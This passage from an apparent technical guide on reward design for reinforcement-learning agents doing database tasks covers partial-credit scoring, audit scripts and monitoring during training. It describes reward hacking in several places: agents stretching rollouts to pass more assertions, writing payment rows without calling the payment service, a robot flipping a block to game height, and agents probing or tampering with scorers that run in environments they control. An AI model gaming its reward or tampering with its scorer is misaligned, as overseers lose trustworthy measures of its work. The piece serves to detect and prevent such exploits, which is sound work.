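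A fixed list of checks prevents this form of exploitation, since the agent can't add to it. Yang and colleagues use such a list in T1, but the agent can still keep working to try to pass a few more assertions. After reinforcement learning, the agent used 94.4 turns per task on the benchmark, up from 31.5, but its success rate on the hardest tasks rose only from 30% to 33%. On six of its failed tasks, it ran out of time after 164 to 473 turns.

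Rollouts can grow longer because of a software fault, even when the agent isn't chasing points. In another of the team's training runs, the average rose from 22 to 30 turns because the program that summarized earlier work failed in 98.3% of its attempts to write a full summary. The agents forgot what they had done and repeated it. A length penalty would have punished them for that fault, so developers should read some long rollouts before adding such a penalty.

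The team's main defence was to remove tasks that are easy to exploit. A language model examined 15,000 tasks for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution and checks too weak to confirm that the goal was met. Its first full review accepted 5,902 tasks and rejected 5,847, with the rest borderline. The team then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and reviewed them again. After 70 training steps, the agent trained on the selected tasks solved 61.8% of the benchmark, compared with 59.9% for one trained on a larger unfiltered set. The difference is less than two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so it is weak evidence that the filter improved the agent. The comparison also didn't measure whether the agent exploited tasks less often.

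A fixed list suits an order with five required changes but not a request to find every duplicate customer record, because nobody knows the number of duplicates in advance. For such tasks, the developer can subtract a point for each false item.

### Reaching the end state without the work

An agent with a general tool for editing database rows can write "15" and "gift card" into the payment row without calling the payment service. The final state matches the target, so even exact-match scoring gives full marks, but no money moves. Partial credit makes this easier to learn, because each row the agent fills in this way raises the score on its own.

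Exploitation of partial credit is a prediction for business databases, but robotics has a well-known example. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which rises when the block is stacked. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised its bottom face while the block stayed on the table.

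The shop can prevent the shortcut by letting only the payment service write to the payment table. It can also compare the row with the service's own record of transfers. Both methods require the developer to build and maintain a simulated payment service. Requiring certain tool calls takes less effort, but an agent that completes the task by another valid route then loses credit.

The scorer needs the same protection as the payment table. T1 runs its checks inside the environment the agent controls and does not detect tampering. Yang and colleagues suggest making the test files read-only and verifying that they haven't changed, but have not yet done so. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) concluded that OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's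 scorer worked.

### Why a proxy that never misleads is rarely available

Fixing one weakness in a score often leaves another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) explain why this is hard to avoid in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

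For the lamp order, exact match is the true reward and 1 − d/5 is the proxy. Among policies that always end like A, C or E, the proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking, though it ranks C above A, which exact match treats as equal. A reversal appears when we add a policy that completes the lamp order 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing.

| Policy | Partial credit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
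| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| 40% E, 60% A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always C | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always E | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit scores the policy that never completes an order above the one that often does. The general argument is similar. Under each reward, every policy has the same average score as some mixture of the best and worst policies. "Always C" scores the same as a mixture with 80% E under partial credit, but 0% E under exact match. The two rewards therefore rank "always C" and any mixture between those values in opposite orders. They can avoid such disagreements only if each policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, which means that they rank all policies identically.

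Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, a proxy can mislead unless it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or scores them all the same. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, but with a finite list of policies, such as A, C and E, useful exceptions always exist. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If each room is either cleaned or not, a proxy that counts two of the rooms is safe. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. For the shop, this means the fields a score leaves out should together matter less than any single field it includes.

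The result is weaker in practice than it sounds because the definition counts any reversal, even one between policies that training would never produce. The paper also stresses that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. A developer therefore can't rule out exploitation from the formula alone and has to check what the agent does.

### Auditing the score before training

Before training, a developer can write and score a few simple scripts that do no useful work. The table shows the scores of such scripts for the lamp order. The second script makes the five required changes and 95 others. The third changes the status to "modified" and the refund method to "credit card".

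| Script | Share of all 1,000 fields | Recall | F1 | Recall with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change everything | 0.905 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Write common values | 0.996 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Each weak formula scores at least one script too high. Scoring by the share of all fields that match the target rewards the script that does nothing, and scoring by recall rewards the script that changes everything. A gate catches the second script but not the third, which changes only required fields. The developer should run the scripts on the whole task set, because the result for a single order is little evidence of how a formula scores tasks where the agent should refuse.

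The do-nothing test revealed the τ-bench tasks that an idle agent passes. No test with a change-everything agent seems to have been published. Both tests are easy to run, but they detect only the exploits that someone thought to script.

A gate should cover any serious harm for which the change-everything script loses no points. *Learning What to Change* trains its tutoring agent with such a gate, so the method is workable. Measuring how much harm the gate prevents would require training a second agent on the same tasks without the gate.

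### Watching and adjusting during training

The most useful number to track beside the training score is the rate of exact matches on tasks held out of training. If the score rises while this rate stays flat, the agent may be stopping early or collecting points that don't matter. Molinghen and colleagues recorded both measures. Without the second, their exit rate of 0.436 could have been mistaken for a 44% success rate, when the team succeeded in only 0.2% of episodes. The comparison can also reveal progress that doesn't show in the score. In T1, the training reward levelled off while the success rate on the benchmark kept rising.

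This practice has been tested as a way to detect problems, but it doesn't prevent them. It also needs enough tasks, because at a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 89 tasks and about 2 with 500. For the shop, the developer should also record how often the agent attempts the refund and the state of the order when the agent stops. If the agent attempts the refund less often as its score rises, it is probably learning to stop before attempting it.

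Developers can reduce partial credit as the agent improves, but the timing is difficult. The incentive to stop early is strongest when the agent rarely succeeds, which is also when exact match provides the least signal. If they wait too long, the agent may have stopped attempting the last field, leaving no full successes to reward. Partway through training, *Terminal-RSI* switched to a reward that favours full success, but it included no matched comparison, so the benefit of such a change is still unmeasured.

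The decision about when to lower c should therefore depend on the success rate, not the number of training steps. At a success rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, so exact match can already guide most updates. A developer could start lowering c around that point and raise it again if the share of such groups falls.
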